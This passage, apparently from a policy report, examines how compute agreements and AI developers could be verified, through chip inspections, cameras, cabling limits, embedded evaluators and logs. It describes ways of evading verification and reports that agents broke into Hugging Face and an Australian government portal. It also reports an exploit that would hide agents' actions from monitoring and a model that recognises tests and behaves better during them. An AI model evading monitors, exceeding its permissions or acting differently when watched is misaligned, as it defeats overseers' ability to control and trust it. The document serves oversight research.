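Scher and Thiergart give visits and cameras the largest role. In their simplest scheme, states declare the data centres that hold AI chips and keep a register of every chip. Inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. If visits are too infrequent to detect chips being removed and returned between them, cameras monitor the chips, and both sides monitor the gates through which equipment enters and leaves. The cameras allow inspectors to rely on the last count until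 the next visit, as they do for sealed canisters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on what the chips compute. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, and neither inspections nor cameras are a separate layer. One layer is security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

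This scheme would still need visits, because someone has to hold the interviews and check that nobody has tampered with the taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could be ready soonest, but it is uncertain how effective those layers would be. A whistleblower programme, for example, works less well if only a few loyal employees know about the violation.

Ansari rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" in his taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, which does not include cameras. He calls inspection the most straightforward way to verify claims, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Many of the mechanisms he considers most useful for a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip, still need research.

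Other proposals use later inspections to check what remote systems report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with usage reports from large data centres. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would later look for tampering and compare their findings with the reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also treats audits and inspections as after-the-fact checks, which would support limits that the chips themselves enforce.

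### How many chips must an inspector check?

If a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly swapped or altered 1% of them, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip. Each chip she picks has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the operator has altered only 0.1% of the chips, she has about a 26% chance of finding one with the same sample size.

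| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | Almost certain | About 60 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,950 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the site. A sample of 300 would work about as well in a data centre with a million chips, as long as 1% of them were bad.

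Whether 300 checks are enough depends on how many chips a violator needs. Scher and Thiergart worry about hidden clusters of around 5,000 chips. Taking that many from one site of 100,000 would be easy to detect. If a state instead took 250 from each of twenty such sites, inspectors who checked 300 chips at a single site would have only a 53% chance of discovering that any were missing. If they checked 300 at every site, they would almost certainly discover a missing chip at one or more of them.

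These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every bad chip she picks. If she recognises half of them, her chance of finding one at the 1% site falls from 95% to 78%, and if she recognises one in ten, it falls to 26%. If her test cannot detect the alteration, she will not find a bad chip however many she samples.

An inspector would notice an empty slot but might not notice a dummy chip with a copied label. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheat. A better test would have the chip answer a challenge using a secret key stored inside it, although they doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable state. The inspector would also have to test the software, because altering it could leave the chip's appearance unchanged.

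Ansari argues that even a state could hardly afford to modify the circuits of thousands of chips one by one. He thinks a backdoor built into every chip during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat. Random sampling would not detect it if the inspector compared each sampled chip with a reference chip that had the same backdoor.

The operator should submit the full list of chips and their positions before the inspector draws her sample, just as the plants at JNC-1 declared their stocks before learning which sector inspectors would visit. She also has to reach the chosen chips before anyone can swap in good ones. If each check took five minutes, as it does for a seal on a fuel cask, 300 checks would take 25 hours, or a little over three person-days. Some servers hold eight H100s, so opening a server to test one chip could interrupt the work of the other seven.

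### Would random racks protect trade secrets?

The layout of a data centre may be a trade secret, so an agreement could limit each visit to a few racks chosen at random. The inspector would then see little of the hall, and the operator would not know in advance which racks to prepare.

This could weaken the check badly. If each rack held 50 chips, the site would have 2,000 racks, and an inspector could check 300 chips by examining every chip in six racks. That works well if the 1,000 altered chips are scattered around the hall. But if they fill 20 racks, as they might if the operator wanted them to work together, she has only a 6% chance of choosing at least one of those racks.

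Checking one chip in each of 300 racks would raise the chance to 96%, but the inspector would see parts of all 300 racks. To protect the layout, the operator could cover everything except the chosen server, or bring the server to a separate room while a camera followed it. Either would reveal less of the layout than an open tour, without weakening the sample. Neither would help the inspector find a hidden room, so she would also need some right to walk around the building.

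### Using cables to limit computation

Cabling can also limit what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them, so nobody would have to see the operator's code.

The idea relies on training and inference having to send different amounts of data. In a common training method, each group works on different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then have to share these changes, which take up about as much space as the model itself. In inference, only the questions and answers have to travel.

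Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. During training, each group would have to send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. For text inference, it would have to send only about 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

Newer training methods reduce this difference. In experiments, groups have trained for 100 steps or more before sharing their results, and researchers have compressed the shared data more than 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if each method saved a hundredfold, training would need 13.1 megabytes a second, still about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text but would slow such training about a hundredfold.

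At that speed, loading the Llama model onto a group of chips would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that opened a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use each opening to share training results between the groups, but the groups would run almost 28,000 steps between openings, far more than the 500 in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. But the openings would have to be short, because a standard fast connection could carry one full exchange in about 16 seconds.

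A secret radio link could also get around the limit. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for training, and a camera in the aisle could easily miss a small transmitter inside a rack. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. An inspector would then have to check the cage as well as the cables.

Researchers disagree about how long such limits would remain useful. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call the limits' long-term value "increasingly questionable" because methods for training over slow connections are improving. He also reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are about 40 times smaller than the Llama model, so they do not show that the largest training runs could work the same way.

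Scher and Thiergart reply that the gap between training and inference is unlikely to close, although the limits would need regular revision. They acknowledge that the limits might block permitted work that produces images or video, and would do little if developers came to use most of their computing for inference that generates training data. They also acknowledge that a state that left the agreement could quickly restore the fast connections.

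### Evidence about the computation itself

If the cabling would allow a forbidden run, the operator has to show what the chips did. One way is to account for their time. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Confirming how the operator used 95% of them may not be enough, because the remaining 3.6 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month.

To check the records, the verifier could choose parts of a declared computation to be repeated. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and a data centre that both sides trusted would rerun the chosen parts. If the results matched, the verifier could be more confident that the declared work took place. But the operator would have to reveal code and data to that data centre, and each side would have to believe that nobody had built a backdoor into the centre's equipment.

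Sensors reveal less about the operator's secrets. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to fool it. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training normally uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could slow training until it looked like inference. The run would take twice as long, which a determined state might accept.

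They suggest using a visit to make the sensors harder to fool. An inspector would read the code of a permitted workload while instruments recorded its pattern of power use and data traffic. After she left, the instruments would check that the chips kept to this pattern, and she would return if they deviated from it. This resembles measuring a canister and then sealing it, except that she would have to return for each new type of workload. It is also unclear how much the pattern of a permitted workload varies.

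Inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with restricted contact with their own country. If AI continued to advance quickly, those secrets could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Another proposal is to put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in. The second processor could record the chip's work or block some of it. Visits and cameras would protect the enclosures, much as they protect seals at a nuclear site.

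### Sites that nobody has declared

Better checks at declared data centres could push a violator to a secret one. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, according to Scher and Thiergart. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed ten megawatts of capacity, so its power use would not make a small AI site stand out. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After three years at that rate, the same computing would need about 1.5 megawatts.

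A state could also split the work among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe twenty data centres, each with 5,000 chips, that together do the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a state that wanted to cheat could afford it. Inspecting only the largest data centres would miss the whole operation.

They propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and track them to their destination. This would not cover the millions of chips already in use, for which Scher and Thiergart know of no central register. If a register of two million chips missed 1% of them, the 20,000 missing chips could fill four secret sites of 5,000 each.

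Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. They also point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If hiding a site is easier than cheating at a declared one, more cameras at declared sites will add little.

The proposals differ on how large a site can safely go unchecked. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors will eventually have to monitor much more, because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips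 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

### Whose camera and whose network?

A foreign camera in a data centre is a security risk because it might record screens, cabling or staff faces, and could contain a hidden microphone or transmitter. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect inspectors to install their own cameras, and want the cameras to focus on the chips. They consider cameras much less intrusive than repeating an operator's computations. They also advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be even less welcome.

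For taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices thoroughly and restrict what they can do. The same approach could work for cameras. For example, the inspectors could bring ten identical cameras and let the operator choose one at random to take apart before the others are installed. Tampering with several cameras would then be risky, though a single altered camera would escape detection nine times out of ten.

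The operator may also control the network that carries the video. Digital signatures would expose a forgery, but the operator could still delay the video or cut the connection, so each camera would need a sealed recorder as a backup.

A separate line for the cameras would solve this problem but might let a thief copy the operator's models. A slow line would reduce the risk. A camera that sends one 100-kilobyte picture every ten seconds needs ten kilobytes a second, and at that speed copying the Llama model would take over two and a half years. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model's weights to about one bit each. That would cut the time to about two months, so a slow line would not be enough on its own.

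Remote checks on a chip's location also need a network. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could show that a chip had probably not left a region, but not which building it was in or whether someone had rewired it. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the challenge from another machine.

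### What already exists?

Data centres already have cameras, fences and electricity meters, and cloud companies keep records of who used which chips and for how long. These systems serve the operators, so an outside verifier would need access to them or its own equipment. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. Ansari takes this as evidence that governments can run a reporting system, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat. He found no independent technical system for checking reported training computation in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom.

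Some components have been tested in experiments or are sold for other purposes. Researchers have tested methods of training over slow connections and software that identifies training. The H100 chip has counters that track its operations, and its security features can protect a computation on a single chip. According to Ansari, the counters were not designed to resist tampering, and the security features did not yet cover the large groups of chips that train leading models.

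The wider schemes are still proposals. They include foreign inspectors who count chips, jointly monitored cameras, verified limits on cabling and a data centre that rival states both trust. Ansari rates inspection as deployable based on its use in other fields, citing nuclear and chemical inspections but no inspection of an AI data centre under an international agreement. He also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, but its authors consider that level not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates, which they describe as quick and preliminary.

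Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed systems. Belfield places trial inspections of data centres in the last of five steps towards an international AI agency. A company and an auditor could start sooner with a small test, like the staged thefts that would check an inspectorate's review software. If the company mixed 50 realistically altered chips with sound ones and the inspectors identified all 50, the inspectors could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 6% of chips altered in the same ways.

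## What follows for auditors' access to AI developers?

An inspector can learn from the chips and cables in a data centre what a developer could have computed, but not whether it tests its models properly or prevents its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) from breaking into other people's computers. To judge that, an auditor has to examine the models and records and interview the staff. The ways of giving auditors this access partly resemble the methods used at the storeroom.

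| Form of access | Nearest counterpart | What carries over | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled audit | Announced inspection | The developer has time to prepare | The model may change within days of the audit |
| Short-notice audit | Unannounced inspection | The developer has less time to prepare | Someone can change a setting before the auditor has logged in |
| Embedded evaluator | Resident inspector | There are few gaps between visits | The developer chooses the evaluator and agrees the terms |
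| Continuous logging | Camera | The record covers all hours | A log can record what a model did, which a camera cannot see |

### Scheduled audits and the four assurance levels

A developer that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, as the Kentucky laboratories could before their announced inspections. How much this matters depends on how much the auditor relies on what the developer provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best available.

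At the first level, the auditor relies largely on information the company provides and can assess mainly the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all such developers. The second level is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. There, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses the risks of the company as a whole. At the third level the auditor would take still less for granted, and at the fourth the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

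Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots. Ruling out deception is a very demanding standard. In 2025, after decades of inspections, the IAEA could confirm for only 75 states that all their nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

At the second level, auditors examine the whole company because a model can do harm before its release. An auditor who tests only the finished product would miss an agent that misbehaves while the company's engineers are using it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of management decisions, and to interview staff.

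They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Automatic monitoring can reveal such a change, much as a seal shows whether a canister has been opened. Suppose an auditor tests a model in January with a certain filter switched on. If monitoring shows in March that the company has removed the filter, the January result no longer counts and the auditor has to test again.

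Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic, thorough assessments for a company's management and safety culture, which change more slowly. They would add reviews after serious incidents or major releases, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automatic monitoring. This is consistent with the Dutch nursing-home study, in which announced visits were the best way to judge how a home was organised.

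The whole scheme is a proposal, and several of its authors stand to benefit from it. They work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and wider auditing would bring these organisations more work.

### What surprise means when the evidence is digital

An auditor would gain much less from arriving unannounced at a developer's office than the inspectors at Kentucky did. She would need the company to give her an account, permissions and probably someone to explain where the files are, so it would know about the inspection before she could begin. An engineer could change a setting while she was still signing in at reception.

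The auditor can still surprise the developer through what she asks for. For example, she could pick one training run from the past three months at random and request all its records within two hours. As at JNC-1 in Japan, the developer would have to commit to its records beforehand, for instance by sending her hourly hashes of its logs. Otherwise it could use the two hours to edit them.

Existing arrangements give auditors little opportunity for unannounced inspections or continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

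Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass, much as polluters could plan around the US Environmental Protection Agency's published sampling dates. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides. If an auditor runs secret tests on the developer's own computers, where staff may be able to read them, she might be able to use each test only once.

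### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with standing access don't have to announce each inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

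OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, as described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length.

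| | OpenAI pilot, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they may see | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
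| What they may publish | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions that METR may challenge in public | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to that of a resident inspector. Its staff have desks and company hardware, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval before publishing.

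Apollo's work at OpenAI looks more like a long scheduled audit, with agreed questions and an end date. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's November agreements and thinks the evaluators are well chosen, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The criticism seems fair, since access to selected material is less than an employee has. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded engagements in the longer term, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

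A team of six is also very small. At the storeroom, six inspectors could watch two doors day and night if none of them took a day off. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable.

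A small team can still find a lot if it concentrates on one thing. The two researchers in OpenAI's pilot found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published their summary. A permanent team could check the patches by returning the following week and trying the same attacks again.

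Who chooses the evaluators matters more than how many there are. Resident inspectors at JNC-1 worked for the IAEA, which had the right to be there under an agreement with Japan. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak here because banks do not choose their supervisors. According to Clubic, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

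Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. That removes one kind of pressure, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

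### Findings that outsiders cannot check

An evaluator's findings help the public only if she can report them. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard its early work with AI companies as an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Non-disclosure agreements covered that work, METR had no right to publish its findings, and there was no formal agreement that they would influence the companies' decisions.

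The new agreements go further, but redactions can still remove the part that readers most need. METR recently investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up its research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow this down. METR stated that the redacted material included some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Readers can see those conclusions and can tell that something is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

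Interviews come with restrictions too. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account of a practice that left no written record would have little effect on the public report. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let employees speak without a manager present.

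### What a log records

An AI agent can open a file in less than a second. An inspector has almost no chance of being present at that moment, and a camera in the data centre would show only racks and lights. A log can record which agent opened the file, when, and which commands it ran before and after.

Random visits rarely catch a brief act that leaves no trace, but a log entry lasts as long as the developer keeps it. An auditor who arrives in December can examine what an AI agent did in June, so even a scheduled audit can uncover a violation that took a second. She can also search millions of entries for one file name, which nobody can do with camera images from a storeroom.

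Logging can also happen in hardware, below the software that runs an agent. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. They think these records could give the most complete view of how the chips are used, but the approach still has unsolved technical problems and requires trust in the chips' suppliers.

A log's weakness is that it usually belongs to the inspected company, unlike the IAEA's cameras. It contains only the actions that the developer's software records, and the developer's staff can often delete it. Ansari argues that hardware for AI verification should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA equipment does, because nobody can make tampering impossible.

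At an AI developer, the agents themselves may also find a way to avoid being recorded, which the canisters monitored by the IAEA cannot do. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also identified a possible way for the company's Codex agents to get past security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. The published account does not establish that any agent used either route. Even so, the auditor has to check the monitoring system as well as its reports.

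Someone also has to read the log. Suppose a developer's agents take a million recorded actions a day, and six evaluators each read 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance that anyone reads a particular action is then 0.6%. If a breach involves 200 actions, the chance that someone reads at least one of them rises to about 70%, but a single action might look harmless out of context. Software can flag suspicious actions, but with the same kinds of false alarms and missed events as in video review.

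### The Australian portal

Discovering a breach can take weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later. ITPro places the case among the admissions made after the disclosure that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Neither the dates nor the rest of ITPro's account shows whether the failure was in recording the agent's actions or in reviewing the records. If OpenAI's systems had recorded the actions in June, a better search could have found the breach within days. If they had recorded nothing useful, more reviewers would not have helped, and OpenAI must have learned of the breach in some other way, for instance from the portal's own records.

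An auditor should ask OpenAI for the log entries of 18 June. She should also ask when a person or program first examined them and who was responsible for reviewing them. The entries and the answers would show whether OpenAI most needs wider logging, better software or more staff.

The pilot evaluation provides a little indirect evidence. METR and Redwood examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, about a month after the breach, and found gaps. The published account does not link those gaps to the portal.

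The IAEA aims to detect the theft of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. The portal breach took longer than that to discover, even by the shortest estimate. If OpenAI had relied on a yearly audit on a fixed date, a breach at a random time would have gone undetected for six months on average. That delay may be tolerable when the problem is a poorly written procedure, but it is much too long when an agent might repeat the breach the next day.

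Incidents like the Hugging Face breach were probably not rare. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The figure is an allegation that OpenAI may contest. If it is even roughly right, the average time to discovery across those incidents would be a more useful measure of OpenAI's monitoring than the history of one case, and an auditor with access to the incident records could calculate it.

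### A model that recognises the test

The observer effect can also arise in the model under test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company and two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, found that the model often recognised their test scenarios as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that it did so openly about 13% of the time, by remarking on the test or refusing to answer. It generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

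If a model misbehaved only when it failed to recognise a test, and it recognised 13% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 13% too low, which an auditor could tolerate. If it recognised 90%, the measured rate would be a tenth of the true one. The published recognition rate counts only the occasions when the model revealed that it had recognised a test, so the true rate could be higher. The dramatic scenarios that evaluators write to provoke the worst behaviour may also be the easiest for a model to recognise.

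Anthropic's researchers tried to remove the effect by identifying patterns inside the model that were associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressing them during the tests. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained some of its improvement but not all. Suppressing the patterns helps to separate the effect of being watched from other causes, which the hospital study in Jaipur could not do, but it may also change other things in the model.

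None of this shows that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made the model's ethical principles more prominent. Either way, an auditor has much the same problem, because she wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Records of ordinary use are an obvious source of evidence, because they contain no test for a model to recognise. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI relies partly on such records. It will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence from internal use resembles footage from the hidden cameras in Québec. Staged tests are still necessary, because the records may include few situations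 in which a model had anything to gain by misbehaving.

### Who can insist on access?

Anthropic and OpenAI give their evaluators access voluntarily, and so far very little law would stop them from withdrawing it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

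The accord's signatories promise four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check whether this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then makes its own assessment (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

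The accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet its promise with an audit at the first of the four assurance levels, on a date it chooses. The committee is the most useful part, because the auditor can report to it rather than to the managers whose work she has examined. The accord also says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

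*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Illinois has chosen a more conventional model in its bill SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. Like announced inspections, annual audits can uncover poor procedures and, if the logs survive, old violations, but they cannot reliably catch a breach in progress.

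The EU AI Act divides the power to inspect. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through technical access, which may include the source code. The articles on these evaluations do not mention unannounced visits to a developer's offices.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in the EU, can make unannounced on-site inspections. The AI Act repeats this power for tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. As adopted in 2024, it also gives the AI Office the powers of such an authority over any AI system that a company builds on its own model. An unannounced visit to a leading developer is therefore legally possible in the EU, but the clearest legal basis for one is oversight of the developer's products rather than of model training.

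Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. It remains unclear how anyone would verify a developer's claims if the developer stopped cooperating.

### What developers fear and how auditors reply

Developers worry most about protecting their secrets. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, and some evaluators work for several companies at once. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, although Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

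METR's team inside Anthropic works under binding agreements and in isolation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems.

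These measures make leaks less likely, but they don't resolve the harder dispute. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the facts a company most wants to protect can also be the ones that matter for judging a model's risks. An AI auditor, like an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant, can sometimes work around this problem. She can do so by testing a model's behaviour without seeing its design. Such tests work less well for judging how fast the company's research is speeding up, because that judgement depends on the confidential details. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks concern for intellectual property has already narrowed the access that both companies promised.

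Each account a developer gives an outside auditor is another way for a thief to get in. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR staff log in with a method designed to resist phishing, and most services accept only approved devices. Staff computers run only approved programs, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR is describing its own defences, so a developer would reasonably want someone else to test them.

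OpenAI took a stricter approach in its pilot. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. This protects the company well, but it could let the company see which files an evaluator opens and which searches she runs. A developer with something to hide would then know what she suspected. Evaluators could reduce this problem by copying a wide range of records at once, or by mixing random requests with the ones they care about.

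The last objection is disruption. Engineers have to explain their systems, managers have to find documents, and a thorough evaluation can delay a release. Danish doctors made a similar complaint about preparing for inspections. An embedded team may spread this work more evenly than a yearly audit, since its members learn where things are and can ask colleagues quick questions. Searching logs interrupts hardly anyone. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted by Global Security Mag, adds that an AI model out of control would itself be a business risk. He may be right, but the company that bears the burden of an audit does not suffer all the harm from a breach, as the Australian government's experience shows.
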